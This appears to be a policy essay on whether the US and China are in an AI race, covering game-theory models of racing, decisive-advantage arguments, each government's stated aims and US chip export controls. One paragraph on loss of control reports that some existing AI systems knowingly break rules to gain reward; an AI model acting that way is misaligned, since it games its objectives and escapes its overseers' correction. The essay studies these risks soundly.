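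In the basic model, only the winner's system can cause a disaster, but a losing developer's experiments can go wrong too. When the loser's precautions matter as much as the winner's, each state gets less of the benefit of its own precautions, so it takes fewer. If neither state knows its capability and enmity is 0.9, this change reduces safety to 55% of what it would otherwise be, unless it was already at the maximum.

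### Laggards and safer technology

Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, model a race over many periods. In each period, a state can wait and learn more, deploy a weaker version of the technology that it understands well, or deploy the strongest version it can build, which is more likely both to win and to cause a disaster. The winner gets 0 and the loser gets −e, where e is the level of enmity between the states. After a disaster, both get −1. Higher enmity never makes this race safer, which agrees with Armstrong and colleagues.

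In Armstrong and colleagues' model, when everyone's capability is known, a closer race is always more dangerous. Stafford and colleagues find that a closer race can sometimes be safer. If enmity is high and the laggard's cruder technology works reasonably well, the laggard gambles on it, because waiting probably means losing. Once it catches up, it can get the same performance with less risk and becomes more cautious. A laggard that is hopelessly behind doesn't bother to gamble. The danger is greatest when the laggard is far enough behind to be desperate but close enough to have a chance. A policy that pushes a hostile competitor from parity into that position could therefore raise the risk to everyone, including the leading country. Stafford and colleagues warn against reading this as general advice to widen or narrow gaps, and think that reducing enmity may work better.

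The other result is that safer technology can lead to more disasters. In one example, with enmity at 0.3, both states deploy the strongest version at every stage if doing so carries less than about a 17% chance of disaster. Between about 17% and 20%, the laggard holds off. Above 20%, the leader waits as well, and if the laggard catches up, both use the safer version. So cutting the danger from 21% to 16% could lead both states to deploy a version they had been avoiding.

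Whether sharing safety research with rivals is a good idea depends on the level of enmity. When enmity is high, states will deploy AI even if it is dangerous, so making it safer helps. When enmity is low, a small safety improvement can backfire, and only a large one is clearly worth having.

### The argument from decisive strategic advantage

The strongest case for racing is that the stakes are close to the maximum because of the prospect of superintelligence, AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every field. AI systems already help to build their successors. If they take over most of that work, each generation could arrive sooner than the last, and a country a few months ahead might pull far away from everyone else. That country could then disable a rival's weapons, including the nuclear forces that deter attack. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom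 called a lead that lets its holder dominate all others a decisive strategic advantage. In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued on these grounds that the United States had to win. Later that year a commission that advises Congress on China recommended an AI programme modelled on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs.

Aschenbrenner added that a lead is good for safety, because a country that is well ahead can use part of its lead to get the technology right. The safety a lead allows, which is the smaller of 1 and Δ/e, does rise with the lead Δ until it reaches 1. But his argument also puts the enmity e close to 1, since a country at another's mercy has lost almost everything. When e is about 1, a lead of 0.2 allows a safety of only 0.2, and complete safety requires a lead of 1. Convincing both governments that the winner will dominate the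 loser therefore reduces the safety that a given lead allows.

The value of winning depends partly on whether the lead would be decisive. In the Lowy Institute's *Is the development of AI really a "race"?*, Sam Roggeveen quotes the writer Dan Wang, who expects Chinese companies to follow closely behind any American superintelligence. Wang argues that unless superintelligence gives the United States a decisive advantage immediately, the country is unlikely to keep it to itself, just as it lost its monopoly on the atomic bomb. That monopoly lasted from 1945 to 1949 and did not let the United States dictate to the Soviet Union.

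The public gap in mid-2026 was around six months. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes an estimate by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse that AI could bring a century of technological progress in a decade. At that rate, a six-month head start would equal five years of progress at the normal speed. That is a big military lead, but countries with bigger ones have failed to disarm a nuclear power, and AI cannot eliminate the time it takes to turn designs into working weapons. The paper also reports that the political scientist James Fearon thinks countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even against a superintelligence, and that others think spies would soon erase any lead. These doubts make a decisive advantage look less likely than its proponents suppose, but they do not rule it out, and a government may act on the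 fear of a rival gaining one even if that fear is wrong.

### What a race would cost the winner

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) grant that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage, and that governments are rational, well informed and concerned above all with survival. The argument for racing rests on these two assumptions, but Katzke and Futerman argue that they are reasons not to race.

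The first danger is war. If China's leaders believe that an American project will soon leave them defenceless, they have a strong reason to attack its data centres before it is finished. Katzke and Futerman consider three reasons China might not attack. If China doesn't understand what superintelligence means, it isn't racing, so the United States has no one to race against. The project might stay secret, but that is unlikely because it needs huge buildings and a great deal of electricity. Or China might think it can win, in which case the race is close and neither country has enough of a lead to take time for safety. China could also keep up by stealing the results, and security that prevented this would give it more reason to attack.

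Rendall and colleagues are less sure that an attack would follow. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until it arrives, cyberattacks might not stop a project, and neither country seems likely to bomb a nuclear power over work that looks harmless. Some strategists would use the threat of sabotage as a deterrent. But Rendall and colleagues think the risk would rise sharply once a rival's AI was visibly improving itself, and they cite the Cuban missile crisis, when Washington risked nuclear war over a shift in power. They also describe ways war could start without a decision to attack. Faster weapons leave less time to think in a crisis. AI is much harder to count than missiles, so both sides might believe they would win a fight. And much of the world's supply of advanced chips comes from Taiwan, which the two countries could already go to war over.

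That is a more believable account than a planned strike on data centres. Concern about a rival's software could help draw a government into an unintended war over Taiwan, even if it would never start a war over the software itself.

The second danger is loss of control, meaning that people can no longer stop or correct the system. Katzke and Futerman's argument is strongest here. A system able to defeat every other country's armed forces could also defeat its owner's, so the greater the military advantage, the more damage a loss of control would do. For the advantage to be decisive, the system must also improve too quickly for rivals to respond, which leaves its developers very little time to test it. Rendall and colleagues point to signs of the problem in existing systems, some of which knowingly break rules in pursuit of a reward.

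The third danger is that whoever controlled the system, perhaps one company or one part of the government, would have the same overwhelming advantage over everyone else in their own country. That could end democracy there, even if the country had joined the race to protect it. This argument should matter most to people who want the United States to win because it is a democracy, and least to a government that only wants to survive.

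Rendall and colleagues describe three risks that overlap with these. The first is that at most one country can win, and it might not be the United States. The other two are war and loss of control. Rendall and colleagues also reply to Aschenbrenner that his plan requires China to do nothing while it loses and then accept American terms, and requires an American government that cares about safety once it has won. They doubt that the Trump administration cares about safety, and they doubt that China is racing to superintelligence at all.

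### Which game this makes

Each of these dangers lowers the payoff of racing alone. Katzke and Futerman conclude that the race is a stag hunt, which they call a trust dilemma, and not a prisoner's dilemma. In their model, each side gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. Their table swaps the other two payoffs relative to the game they describe in the text. With that corrected, a lone racer gets 2 and a state that holds back alone gets 0. Holding back is then the better choice whenever the other side has more than a 1/9 probability of holding back, compared with 2/3 in the earlier example.

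That low threshold follows from the numbers they chose. If racing alone were worth 9 instead of 2, each side would need to be at least 50% sure that the other would hold back, and at 11 the game would be a prisoner's dilemma. People who want to race and people who do not disagree about whether a lone winner would end up better or worse off than under mutual restraint. Katzke and Futerman give good reasons to think the winner would be worse off, provided the advantage is decisive. If AI brings only gradual gains, those reasons are weaker, but so is the case for racing.

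They also describe a case where a rational government goes ahead anyway. The United States is about to build superintelligence and sees a 10% chance of losing control of it. If it stops, it sees a 20% chance that China will build superintelligence instead, and it counts a Chinese military advantage as just as bad as losing control. It therefore builds, because stopping has the larger expected loss. The comparison depends heavily on enmity. Suppose a Chinese project would also have a 10% chance of losing control, and that the United States would lose a fraction e of everything if China kept control. Stopping then has an expected loss of 0.2 × (0.1 + 0.9e), which is below the 0.1 expected from building as long as e is less than about 0.44. An American government that thought it would lose only 40% of everything under a Chinese lead should stop.

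Armstrong and colleagues' scale leaves out the possibility that a disaster is worse than total defeat, meaning a rival's success at an enmity of 1. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, allow for it. In their model each of two states either pauses or races with a 15% risk of catastrophe, and the catastrophe can cost more than a safe win is worth. Four situations follow:

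- Both states pause because they fear catastrophe so much.
- Both race because each fears the other's victory more. This is most likely when they are nearly level, and it includes the prisoner's dilemma.
- Both would pause if they could trust each other to, as in a stag hunt.
- The leader pauses and the laggard races, hoping to overtake.

In a simplified version, two equal states each have an even chance of winning if both pause, and a state that races alone is certain to win. If the winner takes everything, pausing is better only when a catastrophe is at least 2.3 times as bad as winning is good. If the loser still gets 30% of the value of winning, that figure drops to 1.3. Human extinction would exceed both thresholds, so much depends on whether leaders believe that a 15% risk of catastrophe is real.

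Roussel and colleagues argue that belief in the danger is spreading, citing open letters and polls. But public polls are weak evidence of what presidents believe, and two of the paper's seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on developing superintelligence until it is safe. Roussel and colleagues also concede that the room for a pause looks limited for now. Still, Root (2026) reaches a compatible result in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, written for the research organisation RAND. Root finds that conditions for cooperation could arise when a model of the race includes risks that build up over time.

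### One prize, one winner, one mind

Nearly all of these models have a finish line, but the actual competition has at least three prizes, in AI models, chips and use. Dan Wang prefers to speak of winning the AI future because there is no clear end point. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) partly addresses this by counting the returns that states collect before anyone reaches the end.

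Even a prisoner's dilemma can allow restraint when the competition has no fixed end. If two governments face the earlier payoffs of 4, 5 and 2 in round after round, and each promises to race forever if the other cheats, then cheating gains a government 1 now and loses it 2 in every later round. Restraint is the better choice as long as each government gives the next round at least a third as much weight as the present one. Hostile states can keep rules this way, provided each can see when the other cheats. A decisive advantage would destroy the arrangement, because the winner would have no later rounds to worry about.

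The assumption of a single winner is also doubtful. Developers copy each other's methods, train models on each other's outputs and often publish the finished model for anyone to download. When followers can catch up that easily, winning is worth less and there is less reason to cut corners. A country can also gain from a technology that someone else invented, as most countries did from electricity. The race models represent all of this as a lower e, which is reasonable, but e then combines fear, trade and copying in one number that nobody knows how to estimate.

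The last and perhaps most serious simplification is treating "the United States" as a single player with one set of payoffs. Several American companies are racing one another, and would be even if China did not exist. A company collects the revenue from being first, while most of the harm from a disaster falls on other people, so its payoffs can be those of a prisoner's dilemma even when its government's are those of a stag hunt. Companies also influence what governments believe. Rendall and colleagues note that much of the lobbying behind the story of a race with China comes from the technology industry, and compare it with earlier cases in which groups with inside information and something to gain exaggerated foreign threats. AI companies profit when their government's estimate of e is high, so they have a reason to exaggerate it if the government relies on them for that estimate.

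## Checking whether the United States and China want the same thing

The models of an AI race assume that the competitors want the same prize and that only one can have it. If Washington wants to build superintelligence first while Beijing mainly wants AI in its factories and hospitals, both can succeed, and neither has to neglect safety to stop the other. The prize that worries people most is artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most mental work, because many researchers expect superintelligence to follow soon after it. But a government may care more about supplying other countries with AI or growing its own economy.

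### What Washington wants

*America's AI Action Plan*, which the Trump White House published in July 2025, opens by declaring that the United States is "in a race to achieve global dominance in artificial ...". It says that whichever country has the largest AI "ecosystem", roughly the chips, models and applications that other people build on, will set global standards and gain economic and military benefits. That is mostly a contest for market share. The plan also says that slow adoption by large organisations, for example in healthcare, is holding AI back more than any shortage of good models.

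In the foreword, Trump sets a less modest goal of "unquestioned and unchallenged" technological dominance, which two countries can't both have. Even allies may dislike this goal. In *Noteworthy* (2025), a commentary on the plan from the Center for a New American Security, Vivek Chilukuri points out that foreign governments already worry about depending on American technology, and that talk of dominance makes it harder to persuade them to build on it.

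US officials' idea of winning the AI race has changed since the Biden administration. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* (2026) reports that key Biden officials came to think that AGI might arrive soon and suddenly, and that the first country to have it would keep a lasting advantage. They therefore tried to slow China by restricting its access to chips. Trump's advisers are divided. Sriram Krishnan called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction", and David Sacks, then the White House's chief AI adviser, said that winning means "the world runs on the American technology stack".

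A government that expects a decisive race to AGI should keep its best chips away from China, while one that wants market share has a reason to sell them there. Washington has repeatedly loosened its chip controls, which Rendall and colleagues take as a sign that it hasn't consistently acted as if it were in such a race.

Democrats and Republicans in the United States both want to beat China. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) quotes Biden's statement in his January 2025 farewell address that "America — not China — must lead the world" on AI. At a Senate hearing that May, the Republican Ted Cruz and the Democrat Maria Cantwell both spoke of winning against China.

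*Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (Superville and Tang, 2026) reports that a journalist in Ireland asked Trump on September 13, 2026, a day after Amodei had called for a slowdown, whether the AI industry should slow down or face regulation. Trump replied that the United States was ahead of China, that he wanted to keep it that way, and that "whoever wins AI wins". He was arguing against slowing down at home, and he didn't explain what winning would consist of. *Trump rejects 'globalist' control of artificial intelligence* (Datoc, 2026) reports that on September 22, two days before he received Xi at the White House, Trump declared that the United States would keep racing to become the undisputed leader. His later talk of "super intelligence" adds little, since the White House now uses the phrase for AI in general.

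Several American companies, however, are trying to build superintelligence in the technical sense. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) collects some of their statements. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that the company was turning its aim to "superintelligence in the true sense of the word". Meta set up a laboratory to pursue it, and the start-up Safe Superintelligence plans no other product. According to *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025), Altman and Amodei have also argued that a more democratic world depends on democracies reaching AGI before authoritarian states do. Some Americans are therefore in the race that the models describe, but they work for companies, and the government has so far left that race to them.

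### What Beijing wants

In July 2017 China's State Council, the country's cabinet, published its New Generation AI Development Plan, which aimed to make China a world leader in AI by 2030, with a core AI industry worth more than 1 trillion yuan, then about $150 billion. The Chinese wording of the overall goal can mean either the world's main centre of AI innovation, which would put the United States second, or one of the major centres. According to Transformer, American fears of losing an AI race date from this plan.

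Later Chinese policy has concentrated on getting AI into use. In its "AI Plus" policy of August 2025, the State Council called for more than 70% take-up of AI devices and agents by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. The publication Transformer found no reference to AGI or superintelligence in the policy. The policy resembles the "Internet Plus" policy of 2015, and its most urgent aims are to boost the economy and cope with an ageing population.

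In the five-year plan it released in March 2026, China's government promises to "explore development paths" for general AI, which is a weak commitment. China's top leaders had told officials in April 2023 to attach importance to general AI, but three years later the government still had not set a deadline for it. The Chinese term translates more directly as "general-purpose artificial intelligence", which suggests a tool with many uses more than a machine that is smarter than any person. The National Development and Reform Commission, China's main economic planning body, has compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet.

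The published figures on state spending are too poor to settle whether the two countries want the same thing. Amadori and colleagues report a Chinese government investment of 1 trillion yuan in AI and robotics. The announcement they cite came from the Bank of China, a state-owned commercial bank that lends to many kinds of business, so it doesn't show that Beijing has paid for an AGI project. Alexandr Wang, then head of the American company Scale AI, told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States. He was selling AI to the Pentagon at the time, and private investment is far higher in the United States. How the Chinese government uses computing power is more informative than either figure. A state-led attempt to reach AGI by training ever larger models would need to pool scarce chips, and Transformer reports no concerted move to do that.

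Chinese companies are more ambitious than their government. The heads of DeepSeek, Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) and Alibaba have all said they are pursuing AGI. In February 2025, Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, called AGI the company's primary objective, and in September he told its annual conference that superintelligence was the ultimate goal.

Funding for these ambitions varies widely. Transformer contrasts the roughly $2 billion that Z.ai had raised with the $13 billion that Microsoft alone had put into OpenAI. That comparison understates Chinese efforts, because Alibaba promised to spend 380 billion yuan (about $53 billion) on AI and cloud computing over three years. Even so, this is well below the hundreds of billions that American companies are spending on data centres.

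Chinese researchers also disagree about how to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI). Zhu Songchun, who leads a state-backed institute for general AI in Beijing, doubts that larger language models will lead to it. He and Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, think true AGI needs a body and experience of the physical world.

| Who | What they say they want | Could both countries have it? |
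|---|---|---|
| Biden's officials | General AI before China | No |
| Trump's officials | The largest AI ecosystem; "dominance" | No, though second place might be bearable |
| Leading American companies | General AI, then superintelligence | Yes, but only one can be first |
| The Chinese government | AI throughout the economy; world leadership by 2030 | Yes for use, no for sole leadership |
| Leading Chinese companies | General AI; for Alibaba, superintelligence | Yes, but only one can be first |

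The two governments' aims overlap most in the competition for users abroad. Washington wants other countries to build on American chips and models, and Beijing supports the open models that have won Chinese companies users overseas. Zhang (2026) described the moves before the May summit as part of "a contest to shape and ultimately control the next generation of AI ecosystems". Such a contest can be bitter, but it has no set end point, and countries can split the market. It becomes a security matter when a supplier can threaten to cut off its customers.

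### The argument that the race is a fiction

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at Cambridge, made the best-known case against the idea that the United States and China are in an AI race in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025). He argues that a race needs at least two competitors who are trying to win. In his view, the story of a Chinese drive for superintelligence and lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors", and the real race to AGI is mostly between American companies. In passages that Amadori and colleagues quote, he accepts that AI might one day let the leader hold its advantage indefinitely, but he disputes that China is trying to get that lead first.

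Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke, an independent researcher, set out much of the evidence in *China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence*, a 2025 article for The Wire China. They found that most of China's influential policy advisers doubted that AGI was close and thought that current methods would probably not be enough to reach it. China's top leaders had not made AGI a national target, and it is unclear whether they want it. A major 2024 reform resolution, which Xi helped to draft, dealt with economic development and dependence on foreign technology. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke saw no sign of heavy investment in a project like the Manhattan Project.

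The advisers' doubts are the evidence here most likely to be out of date. Models have improved a great deal since 2025, and an adviser who then thought AGI was far away may not think so now.

Chinese companies have let anyone download many of their strongest models, with the government's support. This is better evidence that China does not expect to rule the world with a secret model, because a country that did would be foolish to give its best work away. But open release also suits those who are behind, because they gain users and goodwill and have little to protect. The evidence would be much stronger if Chinese models drew level with the best American ones and the companies kept publishing them.

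Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke also cite China's work on safety, including a new AI safety association that it presented in Paris in February 2025 and a plan for global AI governance that Premier Li Qiang announced that July. These steps suggest that officials take the risks seriously. They are little evidence of whether China is racing, since a government can race and still want international standards, especially ones it helped to write.

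Ó hÉigeartaigh also argues that many people who promote the race story gain from it. According to Transformer, Altman warned American spy agencies in 2017 of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and asked for billions of dollars of public money so that OpenAI could match it. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. Aschenbrenner argued in 2024 that the free world's survival was at stake, and soon afterwards started a fund that invests mainly in energy companies, chips and data centres. The fund reportedly manages more than $1.5 billion. Companies also use the China argument when they lobby against regulation. According to Heeks and He, some critics of the phrase "AI cold war" make the same complaint.

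The story may be true even though the American executives who tell it stand to gain from it. But their stake in it is a good reason to ask for evidence from China instead of relying on their descriptions, and the 2017 claim shows what can happen when nobody asks for it.

The writers who reject the race story also have ties to one another. The Transformer article draws on a paper its writer co-wrote with Ó hÉigeartaigh. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who argued in 2025 that no AGI race was under way, are Rendall's two co-authors, and their joint paper also cites Ó hÉigeartaigh. All of these writers rely heavily on Beijing's public documents, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it might seem.

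### What the argument leaves open

Public documents can mislead, since a government with a secret programme is unlikely to list it in a five-year plan. The American atomic bomb project, for example, did not appear in any published budget.

Still, Chinese plans are written instructions to ministries and provinces, and a false plan would misdirect the people who carry it out. A secret programme would also be hard to hide completely. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British journals had stopped printing work on nuclear fission, and guessed that the research had become secret. Leading Chinese AI companies have kept releasing their models, and Rendall and colleagues see nothing yet like the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race. But there are small signs of secrecy. Amadori and colleagues cite a Reuters report that Beijing has told some AI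 leaders to avoid travelling to the United States, partly for fear that they might reveal confidential information.

The Chinese companies' aims are harder to dismiss, because Beijing knows what they are trying to build and lets them continue. But this is evidence only of what the state will tolerate, and it might tolerate AGI research because it expects useful products along the way. Low budgets don't prove a lack of ambition either. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, told Transformer that betting everything on computing power would make little sense for Chinese laboratories, which have fewer advanced chips and less capital. That explains their behaviour well, but it also means that China would, for now, behave much the same way even if it badly wanted to race. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke can show that China isn't running an American-style race, but it is harder to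 show that it wouldn't run one if it had the chips and capital.

The absence of a Chinese state project is also weaker evidence of a difference between the two countries than it first appears, because the US government has left the largest AI data centres in private hands too. If this shows that the Chinese government isn't racing to AGI, it is some evidence that the American government isn't either, and most of the remaining racing is between companies.

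Finally, China could start racing. Rendall and colleagues think it may feel compelled to if the idea of a race takes hold. There is a little direct evidence of how that might happen. Samm Sacks, a researcher at the think tank New America, was at a conference in Shanghai when the Action Plan came out in July 2025. A Chinese participant told a meeting there that the plan's first line made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails. That is one person's account, and the five-year plan that followed in March was cautious. But a government could change course much faster than it could write a new plan, especially with several companies already working on the problem.

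### The values that AI carries

Some people think the contest is also over the values people will learn from using AI. In *Three Models of Sino-American Competition for the Soul of AI* (2026), Bill Drexel of the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, describes three versions of this idea. He finds that most American leaders assume whichever country wins the contest will spread its values and way of life, as industrial Britain did. Others expect each country to build its values into its products. A smaller group hopes the two powers will agree on rules for the most troubling uses, such as autonomous weapons and human gene editing.

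Drexel doubts that either country will get far enough ahead for its values to spread by power alone, partly because Chinese models are only months behind American ones. He therefore worries more about the values built into AI products. Since 2023, China has required AI services for its public to uphold "core socialist values", which in practice means avoiding answers that the Communist Party dislikes. If developing countries adopt Chinese models because they are cheap, they may also adopt some of those limits. He also worries about Chinese "smart city" systems, which have built-in surveillance.

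The American government also has requirements for the content of AI. In the Action Plan, the White House called for open models "founded on American values" and for tests of whether Chinese models repeat party talking points. It also told agencies to buy language models only from developers that keep them free of "top-down ideological bias", and to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from the government's guidance on AI risk. The American rule covers what the government buys, while the Chinese rule binds any company that serves the public. That is a large difference, but neither government leaves the content of AI entirely to the market.

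How much is at stake depends on how hard it is to change a model's values. When a company publishes a model openly, other people can retrain it, which is much harder to do with surveillance equipment in a police station. In February 2025 the American company Perplexity released a version of DeepSeek's R1 that it had trained to answer questions on subjects the original avoided. Michael Depp of CNAS wants the US government to support more work of that kind. Most users won't retrain anything, so the defaults still matter, but a country that dislikes them can retrain the model more easily than it can defeat China.

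Drexel also concedes that American products may be eroding American values through fake videos and targeted political manipulation, and that American companies helped build China's surveillance system. Where a technology comes from is therefore only a rough guide to how it affects people.

A contest over values is likely to be more hostile than one over customers. The Communist Party regards free discussion of its record as a threat to its rule, so it would see an uncensored American chatbot in Chinese homes as more than a loss of sales. Many Americans would also object to a censored Chinese chatbot in American schools for more than commercial reasons. However, each government can keep the other's products out of its own country, so the contest is mainly over influence in other countries. Neither government wants to lose that influence, but losing it doesn't threaten either one's survival.

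### Two ways to read the same conduct

Two governments can want different things and still behave alike. Ó hÉigeartaigh makes this point about Americans, some of whom want to win a race to superintelligence, while others think that is fantasy and just want to stay ahead in an important technology. Both groups may support the same data centres and restrictions, so a Chinese official can't easily tell which group is in charge.

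*Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976), by the American political scientist Robert Jervis, describes two ways to interpret a rival. In the first, the deterrence model, the rival wants more than it has and looks for weakness. A concession convinces it that the other side won't resist, so it demands another, while firmness stops it. The usual example is Germany in the 1930s.

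In the spiral model, a misreading makes a security dilemma worse. Each side knows its own intentions are harmless and assumes the other side knows this too, so when the other side builds up in response, it looks like aggression. Threats increase the hostility, and reassurance can reduce it. Europe before 1914 is the usual example, though historians still argue over how well it fits. Jervis did not think either model was right in general. He argued that people who seem to disagree about how states behave often disagree instead about what one particular state wants.

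Both models can account for much of what the two countries have done in AI:

| Conduct | Read through the deterrence model | Read through the spiral model |
|---|---|---|
| China's goal of world leadership by 2030 | A bid for dominance | An attempt not to depend on a stronger rival |
| China's open models | A way to win users while catching up | Ordinary commerce by companies that are behind |
| America's talk of dominance and limits on chip sales | A plan to keep China down | A worried leader guarding its position |

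The last row matters because Beijing also has to choose a model. When Trump says he wants to stay ahead, he may mean it defensively, but a Chinese official may hear a demand that China stay second for good. On stated aims alone, the deterrence reading has more support in American documents than in Chinese ones, because the United States, not China, has formally announced a race for dominance.

Pressuring a state is a poor way to find out which model is right, because both predict that it will push back. If the United States tightens its chip rules and China responds by spending heavily on its own chip industry, China could be either an aggressor or a frightened defender.

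An observer can learn more from how a state responds to a concession. An aggressor should accept it and speed up, while a frightened state should relax a little. Washington's permission for Nvidia to sell its H200 chips to China is a poor test because Beijing could reasonably see the sale as a trap. Sacks has argued that it is better to have Chinese AI running on American chips than to give China a reason to build its own, so turning the chips down would not prove hostility. China's response would reveal much about its aims only if Washington gave something up, for example by slowing its training in a way Chinese observers could check.

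Timing also helps, because in a spiral each side's efforts should rise after the other's. The early history fits that pattern a little. China published its 2017 plan two months after a program from Google's London-based company DeepMind beat the Chinese champion Ke Jie at the board game Go. The plan alarmed Washington. In 2021 an American national commission cited China's plans when it called for a fivefold rise in the Pentagon's AI spending and tighter controls on chipmaking equipment, and in October 2022 the Biden administration imposed broad restrictions. But China might have published the plan anyway, and the order of events can't show what each side would have done alone.

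Since July 2025 the pattern has been weaker. The United States announced a race for dominance, and the Chinese government responded publicly with policies on AI adoption, cautious statements about general AI and, by September 2026, a call for "healthy competition". The spiral model would have predicted a stronger reaction, and the deterrence model, applied to China, a push for superintelligence whatever the United States did. There is no public sign of either so far. The simplest explanation is that the Chinese government has not decided that superintelligence is the main thing to win.

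That could change without any announcement. The White House's Action Plan told American agencies to collect and share intelligence on foreign AI projects that might affect national security, so Washington may know more than it has published. Suppose those agencies discovered that Beijing had pooled its best chips and taken its leading researchers out of public view. The deterrence model would fit China well if this had begun while Washington was holding back, but the discovery would point to a spiral if it had begun only after an American crash programme.

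## Weighing what each side does to hold the other back

Governments can announce whatever aims suit them, so their conduct deserves more weight than their statements. A government may hurt a competitor to gain revenue or customers, to protect itself, for example by keeping a technology away from an army it might have to fight, or to harm the other country, either to slow its progress or to force a concession. Most acts mix these motives, but it helps to ask whether an ally would get the same treatment. Governments bargain hard with allies too, as the aircraft dispute showed, so a measure reserved for one country needs an explanation other than hard bargaining.

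| Date | Act | Main motive | Same for an ally? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oct 2022 | US restricts sales of advanced AI chips and chipmaking tools to China | Protection and harm | No |
| Aug 2023 | China requires export licences for gallium and germanium, metals used in chips | Harm, as a warning | On paper |
| Dec 2024 | US restricts AI memory and lists 140 more companies | Protection and harm | No |
| Dec 2024 | China bans sales of gallium, germanium and antimony to the US | Harm, in reply | No |
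| Apr 2025 | China requires licences for seven rare earths and for magnets | Harm, in reply | On paper |
| Jul–Aug 2025 | US lets Nvidia sell a weaker chip again, for a share of revenue | Gain | No, allies need no such deal |
| Oct 2025 | China extends rare-earth licensing to goods made abroad | Harm, as leverage | On paper |
| Nov 2025 | Both sides suspend their newest controls for a year | Gain for both | Not applicable |
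| Jan 2026 | US opens the way for sales of a much stronger chip, the H200 | Gain | No |
| Apr and Sep 2026 | US accuses Chinese companies of copying its models | Protection | Unlikely |
| Aug–Nov 2026 | China admits a few H200s and holds back the rest | Protection of its own chipmakers | Perhaps |
| Oct 2026 | China drafts controls on 23 AI technologies | Protection | On paper |
| Nov 2026 | US restricts Chinese access to chips in other countries | Protection and harm | No |

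### How the American chip controls work

A company that wants to send a chip restricted by American export controls abroad applies for a licence from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which judges the application under a published policy. BIS almost always refuses a licence under a "presumption of denial", but it can grant one with conditions under case-by-case review.

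A performance threshold determines which chips need a licence. BIS calculates a chip's total processing performance (TPP) as

TPP = trillions of operations per second × bits in each operation.

Nvidia's H200 can do about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so its TPP is 1,979 × 8, or about 15,800. The limit BIS set in October 2023 is 4,800, with a lower limit for chips that pack a lot of computing into a small area.

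Companies design chips to fall outside the thresholds. The October 2022 rule covered only chips that combined high performance with fast connections to other chips, so Nvidia slowed the connections and kept selling. DeepSeek trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 of these slowed-down chips. After BIS closed that loophole in 2023, Nvidia built the H20, with a TPP of about 2,370. The H20 is weak at training models but good at running finished ones, because that work depends heavily on memory speed, which the threshold didn't measure.

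BIS also restricts particular buyers. Companies on its Entity List need a licence even for many goods that other companies in their country can buy without one. BIS added 140 names to the list in December 2024, according to *Commerce Department Strengthens Export Controls Through New Interim Rules* (2024). The foreign direct product rule extends American controls to goods that foreign factories make with American technology, so a chip designed in Shanghai and made in Taiwan may need US permission. Covington's *US Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024) says the December rules applied this to more foreign-made goods and added controls on high-bandwidth memory, which AI chips depend on.

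### From loosening to tightening

In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which divided the world into three groups. Eighteen close allies would get advanced chips almost freely, most other countries would face caps, and China would get none. The Trump administration said in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), but it took 18 months to issue a replacement. In the meantime, billions of dollars' worth of restricted Nvidia chips went to data centres that Chinese AI companies used, as The Korea Times' *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026) reports.

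Policy on direct sales changed repeatedly. In April 2025 the administration stopped sales of the H20 by requiring licences, and Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge, mostly for stock it could no longer sell. In July it relented, and in August Nvidia and its competitor AMD agreed to give the government 15% of their revenue from such sales. In December Trump said that Nvidia could sell the H200, which has more than six times the H20's TPP. A January 2026 rule replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review. The government collects a 25% tariff on these chips by routing them through the United States on their way from Taiwan to China.

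Licensing records released by the House Foreign Affairs Committee in November 2026 show that the Commerce Department approved 879,868 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026, about a quarter of the 3.4 million that companies had asked to send. AsiaOne's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026) reports that 272,000 of these were for Tencent, Alibaba, Baidu and the carmaker BYD, all of which the Pentagon accuses of links to the Chinese military. Chris McGuire, a former US official, doubted that the department had carried out any serious security review. He may be right, but the Pentagon added some buyers to its list of companies with alleged military links only after their licences were approved, according to Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026). The Information's *U.S. Commerce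 Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reports that Jeffrey Kessler, head of the department's Bureau of Industry and Security, pressed staff to approve sales faster.

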